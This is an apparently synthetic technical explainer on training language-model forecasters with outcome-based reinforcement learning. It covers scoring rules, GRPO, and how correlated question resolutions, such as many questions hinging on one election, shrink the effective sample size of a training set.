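# Correlated resolutions and small effective sample sizes in forecasting-based training data

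## How language models are trained on forecasting questions

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a rule for deciding the answer. Researchers train a language model on such questions by asking it for a probability, checking what happened, and rewarding it for having given the actual outcome a high probability. Their training sets range from a few hundred questions to more than 100,000. The size of a set is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it, because many questions can depend on the same event.

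Suppose a trainer assembles 400 questions about US policy in 2025, all asked as of September 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives one such question, whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments, and points out that the November 2024 presidential election affects many questions like it at once. If the election affects nearly all 400, the training procedure treats what is mostly one fact, the winner's name, as 400 separate lessons. A model that assumed one candidate would win, and turned out to be right, then scores higher on hundreds of questions than a model that gave honest probabilities.

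A shared cause is an event, like this election, that is unknown when the model answers and can affect many outcomes together. Paleka and colleagues raised the case mainly as a problem for benchmarks, where a lucky bet can put a weaker forecaster at the top of a ranking, but in training the same luck also changes the model's weights.

### Outcomes as a source of grades

Much of the recent progress in machine reasoning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program scores the model's answer, by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method requires answers that can be checked now, which isn't possible for most questions about the future.

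Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes two roles in this process. The predictor is the model being trained, and it gets only text dated up to some moment. The resolver is a separate, frozen language model that has access to later sources and records whether the event occurred. For tasks without a checkable answer, a second model usually judges the first one's output, but that judge has the same information as the predictor and can pass on its own biases. The resolver has evidence that did not exist at the time of the forecast. It still makes mistakes, but because it never receives the predictor's answers, those mistakes add noise without giving the predictor anything to exploit.

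A trainer does not have to wait for new events to resolve. Because a model's weights stop changing when its training ends, any event after the last date in its training data is still in the future for that model, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. A trainer can therefore use a year or two of events whose outcomes are already known. Live training is also possible. The system Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built in *FutureWorld* collects questions at 20:00 each evening, stores the model's answers, fetches the outcomes at 20:30 the next day and only then computes rewards.

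This kind of grade is noisy. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) put noise and sparsity first among the difficulties of training forecasters, because the outcome of an uncertain event is weak evidence about the quality of the forecast, and closely similar events are rare. Chandak and colleagues add that bad reasoning has about an even chance of reaching the right answer to a yes/no question. The standard remedy is to use many questions so that luck averages out, which assumes that the luck on one question has little to do with the luck on another.

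### From question to reward

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a pipeline that later work mostly follows. They took 10,000 yes/no contracts from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events. For each contract, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close. This date was the cutoff for the information the model could use, so they retrieved news headlines from before it and put them in the prompt. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a single probability. The researchers computed the reward by comparing this probability with the resolution, the recorded outcome of the question. If the software could not extract a probability from an answer, that answer got the worst possible reward.

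Markets list a limited number of questions, so other groups generate theirs from the news. Chandak and colleagues had one language model write up to three questions per article, each with background, a resolution rule and an answer taken from the article. A second model removed questions that the article did not settle, kept at most one per article and rewrote any wording that revealed the answer. This left 52,183 of the 744,963 candidate questions. *Future-as-Label* instead describes software that writes each question from articles dated before a cutoff and a resolver that looks for the answer in later ones.

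Pipelines also differ in whether the model does its own research. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, with the forecasting company Mantic, March 2026), Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison ran a research phase once for each question and stored the result, so the model always answered from the same briefing. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model search a dated news archive, open articles and run code before answering, and they trained these research steps along with the forecast. Their model answers each question at several forecast dates, and they grade every answer against the same eventual outcome.

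*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which supplies the archive and the questions for that work, uses several forecast dates per question. With one forecast per day, long-lived events would supply a disproportionate share of the training examples. *Forecast-Dojo* therefore gives an event with n usable days about √n forecast dates, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten, so an event with 49 usable days gets seven. This modest rule limits how often a single outcome counts in the training set.

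### Brier and log scores

Write p for the forecast probability of Yes and y for the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Two scores are in common use:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

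Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score one line of algebra is enough. If Yes has true probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive everywhere else, so moving the forecast away from q in either direction worsens the expected score. For the log score, the derivative of the expected score, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q.

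The guarantee holds on average over the outcomes that might have occurred, and each question supplies only one of them. If an event has a true probability of 70%, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has a worse expected score of 0.30. Yet the forecast of 1 gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over many independent questions, its large losses when events don't happen outweigh its small gains when they do. If all the questions depend on one event, there is only one outcome to score, and the overconfident forecaster probably gets the better score.

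Trainers choose between the Brier score and the log score mostly based on stability. The Thinking Machines guest post reports steadier training with the Brier score and suggests its bounded range as the reason. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used the log score but limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. With that limit, the penalty for the most confident wrong forecast is about 6.9, compared with just under 1 under the Brier score. For questions with more than two possible answers, the AlphaBet work sums the squared error over all the options. Chandak and colleagues use questions with no fixed list of options and ask the model for one answer and a probability q that it is right. Their Brier-type score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. They add a separate reward for accuracy because the Brier-type score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions.

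In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) scores forecasts against the current market price instead of the outcome, using the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume.

### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and here it turns a question into a forecast. Its output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different reasoning and a different probability each time. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. A policy-gradient update adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with good rewards more likely and those with bad rewards less likely. The update applies to every word of the rollout because the reward comes only at the end and doesn't show which steps were responsible for it.

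"Good" needs a point of comparison. A reward of −0.25 is poor on an easy question and respectable on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of this work, gets its comparison by sampling several rollouts on the same question. With k rollouts and rewards r₁ to rₖ, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)/k

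The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO as first published also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, but most forecasting work leaves this out. Both papers by Turtel and colleagues use four rollouts per question, and the guest post with Mantic uses eight.

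A hypothetical group of four forecasts, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, illustrates what the update does. The reward is the negative Brier score, and the true probability of Yes is 60%.

| Forecast | Advantage if the answer is Yes | Advantage if the answer is No | Average at a true probability of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.175 | +0.225 | −0.015 |
| 0.5 | −0.065 | +0.135 | +0.015 |
| 0.7 | +0.095 | −0.105 | +0.015 |
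| 0.8 | +0.145 | −0.255 | −0.015 |

The last column shows what a trainer wants: the two forecasts nearest the truth gain and the two outer ones lose. No single resolution produces this pattern. A Yes most strongly favours 0.8 and a No most strongly favours 0.4, the two forecasts that should become rarer. The useful signal is only 0.015, while the top forecast's advantage swings by 0.4 depending on the answer. It takes about 170 independent resolutions of this kind to bring the standard error of the average advantage down to the size of the signal. Four hundred independent questions would therefore be enough, but 400 questions that depend on one election provide closer to one independent resolution.

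Subtracting the group mean removes only part of the noise from a question's outcome. In the AlphaBet paper, Ye and colleagues prove that, for a fixed question and fixed evidence, the subtraction preserves the expected direction of the update and multiplies its expected size by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of rollouts in the group, so the reward stays proper. *Future-as-Label* credits the group comparison with reducing the variance from noisy outcomes. The subtraction does remove the part of the reward that all rollouts share, such as the effect of the question's difficulty. But every rollout in the group is scored against the same outcome, which still affects which of them score above the mean.

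### What the training sets contain

Most descriptions of training sets give the number of questions, but few give the number of distinct events behind them. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe built on data from the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, gives both. In the table, a dash means that the main description of the set does not give that figure.

| Training set | Questions | Distinct events | Source | Period |
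|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000, plus 100,000 synthetic | – | Polymarket; automatic generation | – |
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 | – | News articles | Resolutions from January 2024 to April 2025 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | – | News articles | Forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 |
| Thinking Machines, guest post | About 10,000 | – | Automatic generation | August 2024 to December 2025 |
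| Han and colleagues | 500 a day, from about 2,047 candidates | – | 72 websites | Live |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | 3,965 question-date pairs | 1,028 | Polymarket, through Forecast-Dojo | August 2025 to February 2026 |
| Thinking Machines, recipe | 3,587, cut to 1,024 by default | 613 | Prophet Arena | Markets closed before 20 October 2025 |

Where both counts exist, questions outnumber events by about four to one in AlphaBet and six to one in the recipe. AlphaBet's extra questions come from asking about one event on several dates, while the recipe's come from splitting an event into its separate markets. For example, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid becomes three yes/no questions, one for each team winning and one for a tie, and only one of them can resolve Yes. Across the recipe's whole dataset, 869 events yield 5,232 questions, but the median event has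 two markets and a few have over a hundred, so the half of events with the fewest markets supplies at most about a sixth of the questions.

The ratio of questions to distinct events is unknown for the larger datasets, and loose use of the word "event" makes it harder to estimate. Turtel and colleagues describe their 2025 training run as covering more than 100,000 sequential "events", meaning questions. Han and colleagues describe the same data as 110,000 resolved Polymarket events, although only 10,000 of the questions came from Polymarket. Some researchers try to limit repetition. Chandak and colleagues keep one question per article, which prevents near-duplicates from a single text but still allows questions from many articles about the same election. Han and colleagues remove some of the similar questions within each subject area, but this would not catch economics and politics questions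 that depend on the same interest-rate decision.

The periods in the table matter as much as the counts. Three of the sets span November 2024, and each contains exactly one US presidential election, however many of its questions depend on the result. Even the number of events is therefore only an upper limit on the number of independent outcomes. The 400 policy questions could each be a separate event on Polymarket, with its own page and resolution rule, and still all depend on that election.

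## What makes questions resolve together, and how to find the groups

Elections are only one reason questions resolve together. The most obvious is repetition. A trainer who asks the same question on several forecast dates gets several training examples but only one outcome. AlphaBet's training set repeats questions this way, as does *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark that grades each event at six points, from the opening of the forecasting window until a tenth of the time is left.

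Logical links come from the wording of the questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each one becoming Pope. If one question resolves Yes, the other 99 must resolve No. Deadlines and thresholds produce nested questions, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. Some researchers create logical links on purpose. For every question, the method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) generates the opposite question, a set of rival outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and a chain of increasingly general events. This is meant to make forecasts consistent, but in a training set it would increase the number of questions much faster than the number of events.

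A shared cause can link questions even when their answers don't logically depend on each other. *Semantic Trading* (Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu, 2025) uses the example of questions about US tariffs on European alcohol and retaliation by the European Union, which is likely but not logically required. A war can link many more questions. Paleka and colleagues examined a version of ForecastBench, a public benchmark, in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions come from a database of conflict statistics. Most of those 3,220 ask whether some type of violence in some country will exceed its recent average, so one regional war could decide many of them.

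Lee and colleagues propose deliberately adding questions that share causes. Alongside a question about who will win a presidential election, the trainer would ask about October polls or a possible coalition, and reward the model for doing well on all of them. They describe the extra questions as independent evidence about the model's reasoning, but this can only be true of the part of each outcome that the shared causes don't determine.

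Questions about the same period also tend to resolve together, even when no single event links them. ForecastBench has 509 questions on whether a particular stock or index will close higher on a later date. In a bull market most of these resolve Yes, even if the companies have little in common. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 yes/no questions that were all drawn from eleven days in October 2025 and resolved in the weeks up to that December. Market and political conditions in those weeks affected the whole set.

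### Surprises instead of outcomes

Two outcomes that agree need not be dependent. The relevant test is whether they depart together from what a good forecaster could have expected. Write qᵢ for the probability of Yes on question i given everything knowable at the forecast date, and yᵢ for the outcome. The surprise is

eᵢ = yᵢ − qᵢ

and it averages zero over the ways the future might have gone. For two questions with the same forecast date, the correlation of their surprises is

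ρᵢⱼ = [P(both Yes) − qᵢqⱼ] / √[qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) · qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)]

where P(both Yes) also uses only what was knowable then. The numerator is the excess chance of a double Yes over what independence would give. An event cluster is a group of training questions whose resolutions depend on the same shared cause, and ρ within such a group is its intracluster correlation.

The reason to use surprises is that they create the noise when rewards are compared. Suppose two rollouts on one question forecast p₁ and p₂. Under the Brier score, their rewards differ by 2y(p₁ − p₂) − (p₁² − p₂²), which departs from its expected value by exactly 2(p₁ − p₂)(y − q). This is the surprise, y − q, multiplied by a number that depends only on the forecasts. If surprises correlate across many questions, the errors in the updates correlate too, and adding questions averages them out more slowly.

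Correlations between raw outcomes can be very misleading, because questions can resolve the same way without being linked. If a question about an earthquake above magnitude 9.3 next year and one about an obscure senator becoming president both resolve No, the match is almost no evidence of a link, since both were near-certain to resolve No anyway. The same problem can affect a whole dataset. Suppose half the question pairs have a 5% chance of Yes on both questions and the other half have a 95% chance, with no link inside any pair. The outcomes within pairs correlate at 0.81, purely because some questions were likelier than others to resolve Yes from the start. The surprises, meaning each outcome minus its prior probability, correlate at zero.

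Negatively correlated questions are just as dependent as positively correlated ones. In a two-candidate race, the surprises on "Will A win?" and "Will B win?" have a correlation of −1, so the second question adds no information. Forecasts of 0.7 on one and 0.3 on the other get the same Brier score. Rewording a question as its opposite flips the sign of the correlation but leaves the information unchanged. Averaging correlations over a cluster can therefore hide dependence. A Republican win makes some US policy outcomes more likely and others less likely, so the correlations between those questions can average to almost zero, even though a model that bet on the right winner would score well on all of them.

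Correlations between pairs can also be too weak to reveal a strong link within a group. Suppose there is one question for each of 100 cardinals on whether he will become Pope. If all 100 are equally likely, the correlation between any two questions is only −1/99, even though the choice of the new Pope resolves every question.

Suppose two policy questions are linked only by who wins the 2024 election. Their surprises correlate if the forecast date is in September 2024, but not if it is in December, when everyone knows the winner, even though the text of the questions is the same. A cluster is therefore a group of questions at particular forecast dates, and a trainer who changes the dates has to find the groups again.

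The same reasoning shows why repeated questions are less than perfectly correlated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance on the first forecast date, and by the second date news has moved it to either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. The news has already revealed part of the original surprise. The remaining surprise has a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.5 at the start, and the correlation between the two surprises is the ratio of these numbers, 0.6.

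### The shared-coin example

In an appendix, Paleka and colleagues use a small model of a shared cause to compare forecasters who bet on the cause with one who does not. Someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. Every question in the set has a 2/3 chance of resolving Yes if the coin landed heads, and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Given the result of the flip, the questions are independent. The coin stands for the election, and the questions stand for policies that are more likely under one winner than the other.

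A forecaster who doesn't know the coin should give each question a probability of ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 1/3 = 1/2. The variance of each surprise is therefore ½ · ½ = 1/4. For two questions,

P(both Yes) = ½ · (2/3)² + ½ · (1/3)² = 5/18

and independence would have given 1/4. The covariance is the difference, 5/18 − 1/4 = 1/36, so

ρ = (1/36) / (1/4) = 1/9.

The coin moves every question's probability up or down by 1/6, and the covariance is the square of that shift, 1/36. Once the coin is visible, the covariance drops to zero.

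Two such questions have the same answer 5/9 of the time, compared with half the time for unrelated questions, a difference nobody would notice from a few pairs. With 400 questions the coin's effect is obvious, because either about 267 or about 133 of the answers will be Yes. The design effect, which combines ρ with cluster size, measures how much information we can lose to such a weak correlation.

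For comparison, the formula gives these values for some other pairs:

| Pair of questions | Correlation of surprises |
|---|---|
| Same event by June (20% likely) and by December (40% likely) | 0.61 |
| One question on two dates, as in the 50% example above | 0.60 |
| Two questions in the shared-coin example | 0.11 |
| Two of 100 equally likely cardinals | −0.01 |
| Two of three equally likely candidates | −0.50 |

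### Block correlation

A single ρ works for a cluster in which every pair of questions is equally correlated. Real questions belong to several groups at once and are weakly correlated with many questions outside them. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that allows for this. The paper is about how to pick a good forecaster from a competition, which raises the same difficulty as rewarding one rollout over another.

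No method can identify a good forecaster under arbitrary correlation between events. If m yes/no events always have the same outcome, a forecasting competition contains only one observation, however large m is. If the events instead form independent blocks of b, with the same outcome for every event in a block, there are m/b observations, and a method can identify a good forecaster as the number of blocks grows.

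Frongillo and colleagues show that entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are, does not reliably separate the hopeless case from the workable one. In their counterexample, a single random draw sets the probability of every event to either 1/4 or 3/4, and the events are then independent, as in the shared-coin example but with a stronger bias. Entropy rises with every event added, because each event keeps some randomness of its own. Yet a forecaster who correctly says 1/2 will look worse than either a rival who always says 1/4 or one who always says 3/4. They report that ordinary cross-correlation has similar problems.

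Their alternative uses two numbers, b and c. A set of events has (b, c)-block correlation if every event has a block of at most b events, itself included, such that learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block changes its probability by less than c. Events within a block can depend on each other in any way, and the blocks of different events can overlap. In their election example, the block for a local race is the set of races in the same state, where a ballot measure can raise turnout statewide, and c covers the weaker national influences. When c is small enough, the number of events their method needs to find a good forecaster grows with b².

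In the shared-coin example, any sizeable part of the set reveals the coin and moves the probabilities of the remaining questions from 1/2 to almost 2/3 or 1/3. Under the definition, c must therefore be about 1/6 unless b covers nearly the whole set. The theorem guarantees a forecaster within ε of the best only if c is at most ε/20. Here ε would have to be more than 3 on an accuracy scale that runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is meaningless, and adding more questions with the same coin doesn't help.

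### Labels, names and dates

To account for correlated resolutions, a trainer needs to know which questions belong together. The easiest source is the platform. Polymarket gives all the yes/no markets on one event a common identifier. Grouping by that identifier reliably finds mutually exclusive candidates but misses nearly all other related questions. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) studied Polymarket markets that resolved in the year to April 2025. They counted 305 separate politics markets with the end date 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, which grouping by identifier would treat as 305 clusters.

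Identifiers also don't link questions across platforms. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared 102,275 events from ten prediction markets and found that about 6% had a logical link to an event on another platform. A training set that pools several platforms will include some of these linked events. Questions generated from news can be grouped by source article, but a big story produces hundreds of articles, so questions about the same story can end up in different groups.

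A trainer can find more related questions by grouping those that mention the same person, country or company and resolve at about the same time. Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets with the same topic and the same end date, which kept the number of comparisons manageable. That rule is too strict for finding clusters, because Capponi and colleagues found that the linked Polymarket questions in their data typically resolved one to two weeks apart. Matching on names can also group unrelated questions, such as one about a company's lawsuit and another about its product launch. It can miss related ones too, since a question on student loans and one on a trade treaty can depend on the same election without having a name in common.

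### Text similarity and language models

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Gebele and Matthes retrieved the 20 nearest neighbours of each market, which included more than 99.9% of the equivalent and nested pairs they eventually verified. Most neighbours were unrelated, so a language model then compared the conditions under which each pair would resolve Yes, which brought the false positive rate below 2%. The whole process used about 200 million tokens.

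They report one error in which the software and the human annotator both missed a difference between two markets. Kalshi and Polymarket each had a market on the highest temperature in New York City, but one used a weather station in Central Park and the other used one at LaGuardia Airport. A trader who treats the markets as identical can lose money, but they are nearly identical for training because a hot day at one station is a hot day at the other.

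Tools built for traders look for logical links between questions, which limits their use in training. For example, Gebele and Matthes classify "Trump wins the presidency" and "Democrats win the Senate" in 2024 as independent because either can happen without the other, even though both depend on the same turnout and national mood.

Saguillo and colleagues give more detail on how often such checks fail. They gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model the conditions of a market and asked for every combination of answers that could occur. On 128 election-day markets where the right answer was known, the model got 101 right. They then ran the model on all 46,360 pairs of the 305 election-day markets. It called 1,576 pairs dependent, an automatic check of the logic kept 374 of these, and manual inspection left 13. Many of the rejected pairs did have a weaker dependence, such as the winner of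 a swing state and the winner of the election, and a trainer would want to find those pairs. The model also made real mistakes, confusing the popular vote with the electoral vote and the House with the Senate.

A model can instead rate how closely two questions are related. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did this for 2,000 combinations of questions and kept the 200 highest-rated for each of their logical tests, to avoid absurd combinations such as SpaceX's valuation given Sri Lanka's rice production. A high rating means that two questions have related subjects, but it is only weak evidence that their surprises correlate.

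Capponi and colleagues tackled the problem closest to the one a trainer faces. They took 778 high-volume Polymarket questions that resolved between April and July 2025, used embeddings to form clusters of about ten, and used a language model to identify pairs likely to have the same or opposite outcomes. Among pairs the model rated with a confidence of at least 0.5, its predictions were correct 62% of the time for April, 61% for May, 73% for June and 51% for July.

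These percentages are hard to interpret as a detection rate. The test compares raw outcomes, so predicting "same outcome" for two unrelated questions that were both almost certain to resolve No counts as a success. A correctly detected link can also count as a failure, because linked questions can still resolve differently by chance. In the shared-coin example, a perfect detector would label every pair as linked and predict the same outcome each time, but those predictions would be right in only 56% of cases.

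A later revision of the work uses a better test, this time on Kalshi. The test checks whether the prices of the proposed pairs move together more than those of control markets with similar price levels, trading activity and volatility in their first week. For price changes over three hours, the correlation was 0.071 higher for the proposed pairs than for the controls, and 0.107 higher for links that the model rated medium or high. The model therefore finds some real dependence, though the effect is modest. However, it processes at most ten contracts at a time, so it can't link questions in different batches.

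For training data, asking a model for causes would probably work better than asking it for pairs. For each question, the model could name the two or three events between the forecast date and the resolution that are most likely to decide the answer. Questions that share a cause would form a cluster, and one question could belong to several clusters. The accuracy figures for pairs don't apply to this approach, and it would miss any cause the model doesn't think of.

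### Prices and forecast errors

Market prices offer a more direct measure of correlation. If a price is a good estimate of the probability, the surprise on a question is the sum of the price changes between the forecast date and the resolution. Questions whose prices jump on the same news therefore have correlated surprises, whether or not their wording suggests it. Capponi and colleagues note that such estimates need long price histories and steady trading, which many contracts lack. Questions generated from news articles have no price at all. Even with heavy trading, an election may be settled in one night, so the prices of 200 policy questions move together only once and provide a single observation of their correlation.

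Forecast errors are available for every resolved question. The trainer picks a reference forecaster, usually another language model, and subtracts its forecast from the outcome of each question. The average product of these errors over the pairs of questions in a suspected cluster estimates the covariance. In the shared-coin example, a reference forecast of 1/2 gives an average product of about 1/36, which matches the true covariance.

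A biased forecaster can produce the same number even when the questions are independent. If each question has a true probability of 1/2 and the reference forecaster assigns it 2/3, every residual is off by 1/6 on average, and the average product of two residuals is again 1/36. Using several language models is unlikely to solve this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation may arise only because all three errors include the same outcome, but the models can hardly serve as independent checks on each other.

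More clusters of the same kind would separate bias from shared luck, because a bias persists from one election to the next and luck doesn't. Training data rarely contains enough of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), on benchmarks built from a handful of sources, points out that standard methods understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. With only one source in a category, no calculation on the sample can estimate how much sources differ. Likewise, a dataset with one presidential election can't be used to estimate how much elections differ.

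### Overlapping groups and global shocks

Most clustering software puts each question in exactly one group. A question about the oil price at the end of 2025 depends on the US election, wars in the Middle East and the state of the world economy, so assigning it to one group ignores two of these. Linking pairs of questions and then merging everything connected puts most of the dataset in one cluster, because the oil question joins the election questions to the war questions, and other questions join those to the stock market. Overlapping blocks, as Frongillo and colleagues define them, represent these dependencies better, but someone still has to decide which links are strong enough to count.

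Most of these methods fail when a global shock links the questions. Paleka and colleagues observe that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic is likely to affect virtually every question with real-world relevance. For forecasts made in autumn 2019, questions about airline profits, the Olympic Games and school exams would have had different platform identifiers, different source articles and little similarity in their text. A language model with no knowledge of 2020 would have had no reason to name a new virus as their common cause. The link would have appeared in prices only in early 2020, for questions that had prices, and in forecast errors only afterwards, with evidence from just one pandemic. A trainer can always record the calendar period that each question covers, and can at least treat questions from the same months as one more overlapping group.

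## How many independent questions a training set is worth

Survey statisticians have long faced this problem. Interviewing ten people in one household is cheaper than interviewing one person in each of ten households, but the answers carry less information because people who live together tend to be alike. Leslie Kish named this loss of precision the design effect in 1965. His formula also works for forecasting questions, with event clusters in place of households and surprises in place of answers.

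### The design effect

Suppose a trainer wants to know whether a model's forecasts are too low on average. The obvious estimate is the average of y − p, the outcome minus the forecast. This equals the true shortfall, the average of q − p, plus the average surprise, y − q, so the average surprise is the error in the estimate.

Take n questions in clusters of m. Every surprise has variance σ², any two surprises in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and different clusters are independent. Each question adds its own variance, σ², to the variance of the total, plus a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 other questions in its cluster:

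Var(e₁ + … + eₙ) = nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average surprise) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent questions the variance would be σ²/n, so the bracket is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In the shared-coin example, all the questions are in one cluster and ρ is 1/9. A set of 100 questions has a design effect of 12 and is worth 8.3 independent questions. A set of 1,000 has a design effect of 112 and is worth 8.9. The first ten questions are worth 5, and the other 990 add less than 4.

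The training set is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 9 independent questions, however many questions it contains. The coin shifts every question's probability by 1/6 in the same direction, so the standard deviation of the average surprise is always at least 1/6. The average surprise over nine independent questions, each with a 50% chance of Yes, has a standard deviation of ½/√9, which is also 1/6.

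*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured a similar ceiling in a different setting.

In the 2025 paper, language models judged the same answer repeatedly. For the model with the most strongly correlated judgments, ten ratings were worth 1.116 independent ones and twenty were worth 1.123, with a limit of 1.130 as the number of ratings grows.

Effective size depends more on how the questions are spread over clusters than on how many questions there are. The table gives the effective size of 1,000 questions under three arrangements.

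| Arrangement of 1,000 questions | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 1/9 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters of 10 | 917 | 500 | 270 |
| 10 clusters of 100 | 503 | 83 | 33 |
| 1 cluster of 1,000 | 91 | 8.9 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.01 between questions removes nine tenths of the information in a single cluster of 1,000, even though it is far too small to notice in any one pair.

The formula matches only variances. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies it to safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates, treats the effective size as an approximation when it goes into other probability calculations. For example, nine independent questions with a 50% chance of Yes produce four or five Yes answers about half the time, so the share of Yes is often close to 1/2. In a set of 1,000 shared-coin questions, the variance of the share is about the same, but the share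 is almost always near 1/3 or 2/3, an error of about 1/6.

### One election and 100 other events

Real clusters differ in size. If cluster g has m_g questions and every question has equal weight, the same addition of variances and covariances gives

effective sample size = n² / Σ m_g[1 + (m_g − 1)ρ]

where the sum runs over clusters. Consider a training set of 600 questions. One election accounts for 400 of them, and 100 other events have two questions each. Let ρ be 0.3 in every cluster.

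- The election contributes 400 · (1 + 399 · 0.3) = 48,280 to the sum.
- The other events contribute 100 · 2 · (1 + 0.3) = 260.
- The effective size is 600² / 48,540, or about 7.4.

Without the 400 election questions, the remaining 200 would be worth 200/1.3, or about 154 independent questions. Adding the election questions therefore cuts the effective sample size by a factor of about 20, even though they were resolved correctly. This happens because the election accounts for more than 99% of the variance when all questions are weighted equally. Giving its questions smaller weights would avoid most of the loss.

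A trainer who puts the average cluster size into the simpler formula will overestimate the effective sample size. The set's 101 clusters average 5.9 questions each, which gives a design effect of about 2.5 and an effective size of about 242. The average has to be taken over questions instead of clusters. A randomly chosen question belongs to a cluster of 267 questions on average, and with m = 267 the simpler formula again gives an effective size of 7.4.

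### From averages to gradients

Training adds up gradients, the directions in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the reward. The steps below combine the algebra of the Brier score with the definition of a policy gradient, and do not come from a published paper.

For one question, let μ be the policy's mean forecast, averaged over all the rollouts it might produce. If the outcome is y, the expected reward over rollouts is

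E[−(p − y)²] = −E[p²] + 2yμ − y²

The last term does not depend on the model's weights. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to those weights, the expected policy gradient is

g = −∇E[p²] + 2y∇μ

The outcome enters only through 2y∇μ. Since y is the true probability q plus the surprise e, this term splits into 2q∇μ, which belongs to the correct update, and 2e∇μ, which is noise. For two questions the noise covaries as

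Cov(g₁, g₂) = 4 · Cov(y₁, y₂) · ∇μ₁∇μ₂ᵀ

where the covariance of the outcomes is conditional on what was knowable at the forecast date. The final factor is a matrix that pairs the sensitivity of the first mean forecast to each weight with the sensitivity of the second.

GRPO changes little here, because subtracting the group mean shrinks the correct update and the outcome noise by the same factor. Sampling rollouts adds noise, but this noise is independent between questions and, unlike the surprise, averages out with more rollouts. The result has the same form under the log score, with the policy's mean log-odds in place of 2μ.

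The formula is exact for a batch of questions scored with the same model weights, before any clipping of the update. Over a whole run, the weights change and early outcomes influence later gradients, so the formula describes how noise enters training but not its effect on the final model.

### A different size for each thing learned

The covariance is a product, so correlated surprises do no extra harm unless training on the questions also moves the same parameters. To a first approximation, the inner product of ∇μ₁ and ∇μ₂ measures how much a step that raises the first forecast also raises the second. If a model forecasts both student loans and a trade treaty by guessing who will win the election, the inner product for those two questions will be large. If it reasons about them separately, the inner product may be close to zero, and an unusual election result then produces two small errors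 in different parameters instead of one larger error.

In *Learning from Networked Examples*, Wang, Guo and Ramon (2014) define effective sample size as the number of independent examples that would estimate a particular quantity as accurately as the actual data does. One training set can therefore have several effective sizes, depending on the quantity being estimated.

Suppose 400 policy questions have the probabilities of the shared-coin example. If one candidate wins, 200 have a 2/3 chance of Yes and the other 200 have a 1/3 chance. If the other candidate wins, the two halves swap probabilities. Surprises now have a correlation of 1/9 within each half and −1/9 between the halves. Suppose also that training can change three things about the model, and each change moves every forecast it affects by the same amount.

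| What training changes | Effect on the 400 forecasts | What the questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer has the required format | None | No outcome noise |
| The general tendency to forecast Yes | All rise | 450 |
| The belief about who wins | 200 rise, 200 fall | 8.8 |

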